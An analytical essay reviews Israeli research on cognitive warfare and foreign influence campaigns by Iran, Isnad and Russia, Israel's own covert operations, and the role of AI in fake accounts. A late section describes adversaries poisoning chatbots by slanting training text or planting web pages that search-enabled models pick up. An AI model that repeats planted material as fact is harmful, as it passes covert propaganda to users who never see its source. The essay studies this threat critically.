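Online, fake Israeli accounts and imitation news channels repeated these themes and exaggerated the destruction, often with AI-generated images. One account, "Yitzhak al-Hamoumi", aroused suspicion because it had too many followers for its age, gave its location as West Asia and shared material from an Iranian news agency.

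The paper's figures come from Cyabra, a company that detects fake accounts. It counted more than 37,000 manipulative or AI-based items, with over 145 million views (about 3,900 per item) and 9.4 million interactions. These figures measure reach but do not show how many viewers were Israeli, believed what they saw or changed their minds. The paper has no opinion polls and does not compare attitudes before and after the campaign, so it is much better evidence of what Iran tried to do than of what it achieved.

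Even Iran's intentions are uncertain. Scattered launches could be meant to wear people down, but an army that is losing launchers and has to hide the rest would likely fire the same way. *From Missiles to Minds*, published by the Israeli counter-terrorism institute ICT, also treats the strikes as tools of influence, but it adds little evidence if both institutes inferred the motive from the same pattern of fire.

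The paper also uses "deterrence" loosely. JISS, a Jerusalem think tank, describes Iran's approach as compellence, the economist Thomas Schelling's term for pressure that forces an opponent to change course. Deterrence aims to prevent an action. By this distinction, Iran was trying to deter Gulf states from joining the war and to compel the United States and Israel to end it.

### Can anyone test the idea?

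Critics can object that the concept is too broad. Kuperwasser and Siman-Tov write that every use of military force and every political process has a cognitive dimension, which leaves very little outside a cognitive campaign. They reply by separating actions meant to change minds from those that do so as a side effect, and by assessing the expected influence in advance. This works for planners who write down whom they want to influence and how, but it helps outsiders much less because they have to guess at the intention, as with Iran's missiles.

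The two editors also suggest that showing one can get past an opponent's defences sometimes has an influence of its own. By that standard, an operation could succeed without changing anyone's opinion on the subject of its messages.

They call it "highly problematic" to judge an operation only by exposure or user responses, and add that even a visible change in opinion is hard to trace to one cause. One of their contributors, Haim Assa, is less careful. He credits the consultancy Cambridge Analytica with helping Donald Trump to win in 2016, but offers no evidence that the company's messages changed votes. The Iran paper, seven years later, still relies on views and interactions. Surveys before and after an operation, with a similar group that did not receive the messages, would be a better test, though hard to run in wartime.

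### Israel's own covert operations

Israel also runs covert influence operations, which makes it harder for it to condemn those of others. Siman-Tov and Fridman describe how the Ministry of Strategic Affairs adopted the army's concept to fight campaigns against Israel's legitimacy. From 2016 the ministry wanted to use "offensive intelligence tools" to cast doubt on its opponents' information, divide their organisations and force them to stop work. The government moved to exempt the ministry from the freedom of information law, and the ministry used civilian contractors partly to keep its role ambiguous.

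In June 2024 the New York Times reported that Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs had paid Stoic, a Tel Aviv firm, about $2 million for a campaign aimed at American lawmakers and the American public. The campaign used hundreds of fake accounts posing as Americans to urge members of Congress to fund Israel's military. The ministry denied involvement. Haaretz reported that staff of the army's Influence Department had secretly run a Telegram channel that showed Israelis graphic images of dead Hamas fighters. The army first denied this, then admitted it in February 2024 and said nobody had authorised the channel.

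Siman-Tov's 2019 chapter suggests treating covert foreign intervention in a democracy's debate as illegitimate. If the New York Times report is right, the Stoic campaign was illegitimate by that standard. Arguing that deceiving an enemy in wartime is different from deceiving an ally's voters would defend only operations against an enemy.

Siman-Tov has not dealt with the problem in his main writings on the subject. The 2019 chapter leaves offensive operations for later discussion. His article with Fridman describes the Ministry of Strategic Affairs' secrecy, but criticizes military dominance and poor coordination instead. In a later Jerusalem Post article, he urged Israel to move "from defense to offense" and to use generative AI to amplify its voice and reinforce its credibility. The 2026 paper on Iran examines fake accounts that pose as Israelis, but does not mention the fake American accounts.

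## Foreign interference in Israel and the part played by AI

In his recent work, Siman-Tov examines how foreign states and movements pose as Israelis online, and why Israel has been slow to respond.

### Two distinctions

In *A Conceptual Failure*, an article INSS published in July 2026, Siman-Tov and Fridman distinguish influence from interference. Countries and organisations try to influence one another all the time, often legitimately. For example, an international body that gives grants to help disadvantaged Israelis is exercising influence. Influence becomes interference when the target country sees it as contrary to its values, norms or laws.

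This leaves a lot to the judgment of the target's government, which could call any unwelcome foreign criticism interference. The two authors object that the State Comptroller, Israel's public auditor, used the broad word "influence" in a report that month. Yet that report, *The National Response to Foreign Influence in the Digital Sphere* (2026), has the tighter definition, covering only illegitimate acts by which a foreign actor covertly tries to harm a state. Siman-Tov himself suggested secrecy as the test in 2019. This test is useful because Israelis can allow for the bias of a foreign minister who criticises them openly, but not for that of a foreigner posing as their neighbour.

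The second distinction is between foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI) and domestic information manipulation (DIMI). Siman-Tov explained it in *Foreign influence campaigns threaten trust in Israel’s elections*, an August 2026 article in The Jerusalem Post also headlined "War of trust". By DIMI he means local political speech that may be harsh or offensive but is a legitimate part of democracy. He says the state has a duty to act against hostile foreigners, but he calls government involvement in domestic debate a red line. Foreign operators blur the difference by amplifying real Israelis, so officials hold back for fear of seeming to meddle in politics. He considers this the main reason Israel has no systematic response.

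### Iranian operations, 2020–2022

In *Foreign Interference and Iranian Influence on Social Networks in Israel* (INSS, 2024), Orpaz and Siman-Tov examined fake accounts aimed at Israelis. They worked mainly from screenshots, together with reports by Meta, the research company Graphika and FakeReporter, an Israeli watchdog that tracks fake accounts.

They looked for three kinds of evidence. Stolen photographs, copied posts and usernames with a fixed pattern suggest that an account is fake. Mistakes in Hebrew, backward question marks and foreign phone numbers suggest that its operator is abroad. A phone set to Persian and Iran's time zone, or confirmation from the platform, points to Iran. They warn that no single sign is enough.

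| Operation | Whom the accounts posed as | Size | Evidence about the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Black Flags IL", 2020 | Protesters against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu | 12 Facebook accounts, 2 pages and 307 Instagram accounts | Facebook found links to an IT company in Tehran |
| ADUK, from 2020 | An ultra-Orthodox association | 770 Telegram followers in March 2022 | Meta confirmed to the BBC that Iranians ran it |
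| Contacts with activists, 2021 | Right-wing Israelis | About 10 accounts in about 90 Facebook groups | Channel 12 news called the network Iranian |
| Call for a far-right party to run alone, 2022 | Israeli men, using photographs of estate agents | 40 Twitter accounts | None specific to this operation |
| Calls to boycott the 2022 election | Mainly Netanyahu's opponents | Hundreds of Twitter accounts, in two waves | None specific to this operation |
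| Claims of fraud after the 2022 election | Right-wing voters | About 15 accounts with over 1,000 fake followers | None specific to this operation |

The early work was often crude. Some Black Flags accounts had Hebrew names but pictures of women in hijab, and others used stock photographs that still had the agency's watermark. Most of the operations got little response from Israelis, but there were exceptions. A senior police officer, for example, read out on television a call for violence from a fake protest account.

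Orpaz and Siman-Tov concluded that Iran was probably behind most of the operations and wanted to deepen Israel's divisions rather than help one side. Their evidence was limited because the platforms had already deleted much of the material. The sample also contains only detected operations, so it probably overrepresents clumsy ones. Orpaz and Siman-Tov admit that in most cases they could not be certain the accounts were foreign.

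Siman-Tov was less cautious in "War of trust", where he wrote that INSS research had shown "Iranian actors" trying to suppress the Arab vote in 2022 and spreading claims of a stolen election. If he meant the 2024 study, it does not support attributing this activity to Iran so firmly, because the evidence implicating Iran comes from the earlier operations.

### When a fake account supports a real protest

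The 2021 operation tests the line between FIMI and DIMI. Its operators combined pictures from the fake accounts with photographs of real activists in an invitation to a demonstration. Real activists then shared the invitation in groups connected to Likud, Netanyahu's party. Under Siman-Tov's rule, the state may pursue the fake accounts but not the demonstration or the Israelis who shared the invitation. This is sensible because the activists' opinions were their own, even if an Iranian helped to spread them.

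The rule is harder to apply when real people post in a group run by a fake account, because closing the group also deletes what they wrote. In 2025 FakeReporter warned every member of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, about an Iranian-run fan group for one lawmaker. According to Ynetnews' *Foreign-run social media ‘sleeper cells’ trying to sway upcoming elections, watchdog warns*, the group had stayed online despite repeated alerts to Meta and to cyber officials.

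The rule that the state must act against foreign operators but stay out of domestic campaigning can't be applied when nobody knows who the operator is. Ettinger (2026), in *Ben-Gvir’s secret online army?*, reported that FakeReporter had found more than 100 AI-generated profiles promoting Otzma Yehudit, Itamar Ben-Gvir's far-right party. Officials could find out whether foreigners or Israelis ran the profiles only by investigating, which would already have involved them in a campaign dispute.

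Siman-Tov's category of DIMI is also too generous, because a hundred invented voters are not citizens exercising free speech, whoever invented them. In 2024 he and Orpaz recommended banning the trade in fake profiles and giving the authorities powers against people who run them, measures that would presumably apply to Israelis too. A general rule against fake accounts fits these cases better than his later red line. It would let platforms act before anyone had established the operator's nationality, and let the security services concentrate on foreign cases.

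In an Israel Democracy Institute survey of Israelis, 56.5 per cent expected domestic actors to try to influence the 2026 election results improperly, and 49.4 per cent expected foreign interference.

### Isnad

Isnad is a network linked to the Muslim Brotherhood, the Islamist movement, rather than to a government. It appeared in late 2023 and presented itself as a group of volunteers for the Palestinian cause. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Meet ISNAD*, tens of thousands of participants coordinated through Telegram and posted in Hebrew and other languages, often posing as Israelis. Israel's State Comptroller cites only 300 to 1,000 fake profiles on X from December 2023 to August 2024. Both figures may be right, since many people in a Telegram channel never post.

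During the war, Isnad pressed for an end to the fighting on terms that suited Hamas. Siman-Tov said in 2025 that it singled out the Israeli left to increase opposition to the war. INSS lists a February 2026 paper on the network among his publications. According to ThinkTankWeekly's summary of the paper, *The ISNAD Campaign Against Israel* (2026), the network turned to long-term "sociological warfare" after the fighting in Gaza ended. Its messages attacked the legitimacy of state institutions, encouraged extreme polarisation and urged Israelis to emigrate.

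The paper draws on an analysis of social media, which is good evidence that the accounts changed what they were posting but weaker evidence of a long-term strategy. A network that has lost its main subject has to post about something else, whether or not it has a long-term strategy.

War with Iran began five days after the paper came out. In the next ten days Isnad published more than 2,300 posts and comments on X, according to Ynetnews' *Iran’s propaganda machine is already operating inside Israel — in Hebrew*. They received over 660,000 impressions, or fewer than 300 each on average. But one share by an influencer can matter more than hundreds of posts that nobody notices, and Yoav Eliassi, an influencer known as "The Shadow", shared a post by one of the network's profiles, "Nira Levy".

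### The October 2026 election

INSS dates its joint report with FakeReporter to 1 November 2026, after the vote on 27 October. But on 22 October the Israeli news site mako had already described the findings of what is evidently the same report, by Siman-Tov, Citrinowicz, Amit Cohen, David, Gitit Bar-On and Amit Sharon.

INSS tracked Isnad on X with a collection tool from the company Xpoz. For other networks, the six authors drew on FakeReporter's records and on research by the companies Golden Owl, Alethea and ClearSky. They found Iran, Isnad and the Russian operation Doppelgänger all active in Hebrew, with no sign that they coordinated. The networks posted about the causes of the October 2023 disaster, the conscription of ultra-Orthodox men, religion and the state, and trust in the leadership. They gave different audiences contradictory messages, but all the messages expressed suspicion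 and despair.

The report separated direct attempts to influence an election from older campaigns that exploit the attention an election brings, and placed most of its findings in the second group. It predicted that the activity would continue after the vote, and treated changing votes as at most a secondary aim.

The most successful account they describe belonged to "Miriam Kozak", an invented Israeli with more than 20,000 followers on X and millions of views. The persona also ran a Facebook group that claimed to support the lawmaker Naama Lazimi and posted inflammatory AI-generated material. FakeReporter was sure the account was foreign but said only that it might be Iranian. X removed it about two weeks before the election.

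On 22 October the Shin Bet announced that it had identified and removed several accounts after consulting the State Attorney's cyber department and the Central Elections Committee. It did not name the countries responsible, according to Rad (2026) in *Iran-Linked Accounts Pose as Israelis Before Vote, Researchers Say*. The police then removed more accounts from X, The Jerusalem Post reported in *Police remove X accounts involved in attempting to influence election*. Foreign interference in the campaign is well documented, but nobody has shown that it changed the result.

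### Division or a preferred candidate

Siman-Tov writes in "War of trust" that the adversary "is not trying to crown a winner". The journalist Dan Perry disagrees and argues that foreign adversaries also favour candidates.

Iran's record mostly supports Siman-Tov. Iranian accounts attacked Netanyahu's government in 2020 and the government of his rival Naftali Bennett in 2021, so they opposed whoever was in power. A researcher who saw only one of these campaigns could easily mistake it for support for the other side. This is a real risk because Iranian operators keep their accounts separate so that investigators cannot connect them (Israel Hayom, 2026).

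Russia's behaviour fits less well. In 2025 Russian operatives posed as Netanyahu's opponents and called for his removal, according to JISS's *The Shin Bet Must Confront Russian Political Interference in Israel*. This campaign could have been meant to divide Israelis, but it was also clearly directed against Netanyahu, and a state can have both aims. Siman-Tov refers to a single "adversary", which obscures the differences between Iran, Russia and Isnad. The October report is more careful than his article because it allows for a secondary aim.

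A campaign can also help a candidate unintentionally. The accounts that urged Netanyahu's opponents to boycott the 2022 election would have helped him if anyone had followed their advice.

Reports from the 2026 vote need similar care. Radio Farda, citing Haaretz, reported on a network of fake Iranian accounts that urged Israelis to support Netanyahu on election day. This may not mean that Tehran favored him, because the Palestine News Network had described pro-Netanyahu accounts with earlier ties to a campaign against Iran. If these were the same accounts, Iran's enemies probably ran them.

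### Reach and effect

As with Iran's wartime campaign, most of the available figures measure reach, not changes in opinion. JISS judged that the Russian campaign against Netanyahu had limited impact, although Doppelgänger produces political material on an industrial scale. Orpaz and Siman-Tov also accept that effects are very hard to estimate. They recommend removing suspected foreign networks whatever their impact, which is reasonable for fake accounts because deleting them does little harm.

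Romania's Constitutional Court annulled an election result after an investigation into an alleged campaign on TikTok. An Israeli court considering such a serious step would need strong evidence and would want to know whether interference had changed votes, which view counts cannot show. Siman-Tov also notes a fear in Israel that politicians will use doubts about the election's integrity as a pretext for rejecting the result. Exaggerated claims of foreign influence would help them do so.

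### What AI adds

Siman-Tov's main claim about AI is that it makes deception easier to carry out and harder to spot. In October 2025, Levaton quoted him in *AI tools supercharge foreign influence campaigns targeting Israelis on social media* as saying that "the method of influencing the masses today is through ChatGPT". He called such tools "training wheels" for the people behind the campaigns. The tools help them write, illustrate and distribute material, and remove the awkward phrases that used to give foreigners away.

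Later events support Siman-Tov's view on language. Broken Hebrew was one of the main clues in the 2020–2022 study. Ynetnews' *The network of fake online profiles targeting Israeli society* later described dozens of coordinated AI-made profiles, probably Iranian, whose Hebrew was flawless. Researchers who relied on grammar must now rely more on timing, links between accounts, and data that only the platforms hold.

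The Israel Internet Association found that AI had generated one in five of the false items, and 41 per cent of the false images, that fact-checkers examined during the June 2025 war with Iran. People had made most of the fakes in other ways, such as reusing old footage or editing a picture. The figures cover only items that fact-checkers chose to examine, and the share made with AI may have risen since. Tuquero (2026) reported that Iran released AI-generated images through state-linked channels during the 2026 war.

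Siman-Tov has said little about deepfakes, which are realistic synthetic images or recordings of people. He and Orpaz recommended investing in software to detect them. He told Levaton that people should first ask whether a picture makes sense, and only then whether AI made it. His example was a doctored photograph of Syria's president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, embracing a woman. This advice helps against absurd fakes, but a skilled operator will choose something plausible. The fake Israelis of 2026, for example, succeeded because they said what real Israelis were already saying.

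Campaigns that are cheaper to produce do not necessarily reach an audience. Mark Ginsberg's Jerusalem Post article *Israel struggles to counter AI-powered foreign disinformation campaigns*, a follow-up to "War of trust", says that nearly one in five identified campaigns got material into the Israeli media as genuine news. That would be a serious effect, but Ginsberg gives no source for the figure.

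Siman-Tov's more recent concern is chatbots. The Jerusalem Post published his article *The fight for legitimacy now runs through algorithms* in November 2025, according to INSS. By July 2026 he and Fridman were describing language models as a new layer between people and their sources. Someone who asks a chatbot about a war may never see the pages its answer is based on. An adversary can therefore plant material for chatbots to find instead of trying to persuade each reader.

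This can happen in two ways. A developer may train a model on slanted text, which affects its answers until the developer corrects the model. Or a chatbot may search the web while answering and pick up a planted page, in which case removing the page may be enough. Siman-Tov and Fridman put both under "pollution" of sources and data poisoning, although the remedies differ. The danger is plausible, and Siman-Tov and Even warned of a version of it in 2020, when they wrote about corrupted data in intelligence systems. But the 2026 article gives no example of a chatbot passing planted material to Israelis and no estimate of how often it happens. Researchers could find out by regularly asking the main chatbots the same questions in Hebrew and checking which sources they use.

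INSS also uses the idea very broadly. In one study, it accuses a Wikipedia editor, Iskandar323, of "knowledge poisoning" over nearly twelve years, through reframing and omission as well as false information. Wikipedia banned the editor in early 2026 for breaking restrictions on articles about the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. Slanted editing can mislead readers and the models that learn from Wikipedia, but if "poisoning" includes any persistent bias in selecting facts, the term no longer distinguishes a covert foreign operation from an argument about history.

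### The "conceptual failure"

The Comptroller published his report on 7 July 2026. As of March that year, Israel had no comprehensive policy on foreign influence online and no authority in charge of the response. Monitoring and public education had gaps, and officials did most of their preparation shortly before elections. According to Siman-Tov, nine years had passed since Israel first identified the threat.

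Six days later Siman-Tov and Fridman argued that these were symptoms of a "conceptual failure". Israel had no agreed idea of what the threat was, so each institution treated the part it recognised:

- Intelligence agencies look for hostile foreigners. They can identify and disrupt an operation, but secrecy stops them from warning the public quickly, and they are reluctant to monitor domestic politics.
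- Ministries that handle public messaging try to tell a better story. This works in an honest competition of ideas, but much less well when an opponent is flooding the debate with fakes.
- Lawyers, regulators and civil society groups try to label or remove false content. Labels help only if readers act on them, and they do not touch the strategy behind the campaign.

Exposure can also serve that strategy. If Iranians pose as left-wing protesters and a newspaper reveals it, the protesters' opponents can dismiss the whole movement as Iranian, and the protesters begin to suspect one another. Siman-Tov and Fridman write that a campaign achieves its aim "more often than not" only after exposure, but they give no count of cases.

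In 2026, an account called "Daniel Omer" posted an image wishing Netanyahu the fate of Nicolae Ceausescu, the Romanian dictator shot by a firing squad in 1989. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that Netanyahu's supporters circulated it as proof of incitement by his opponents, but FakeReporter linked the account to an Iranian operation. The post had inflamed people before it was exposed, and the exposure gave them a reason to calm down. Siman-Tov and Orpaz concluded in 2024 that publicity was usually worth the risk, with delays where national security or further research required them, and that still seems the better general rule.

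The Comptroller wants the National Security Council to draw up a framework for a coordinating body under the Prime Minister's Office, with its own budget and powers. Siman-Tov and Fridman agree, but say the body will repeat old failures unless the government first settles the definition of the threat, the aims of the response and who does what. They also want protection of online debate to become a permanent part of national security, with ways to measure the threat and the public's resilience. In their view, civil society groups should receive steady funding, access to technology and official status, and the framework should be flexible enough to cover new dangers such as AI.

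Siman-Tov's own account in "War of trust" suggests that officials understand the threat but are held back by fear of the political consequences of acting on it. A new office would still need a clear mandate to know what to do, but a better definition will not remove that fear. Clear legal powers might, and Israel's Supreme Court has already recommended legislation to authorise the Justice Ministry unit that asks platforms to remove content.

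Placing the proposed body under the Prime Minister's Office would make the problem worse, because the body would have to decide during a campaign whether accounts attacking the prime minister were foreign. Siman-Tov and Fridman call for freedom of expression and public oversight, but they do not explain how the body could stay independent of a prime minister who is running for re-election.
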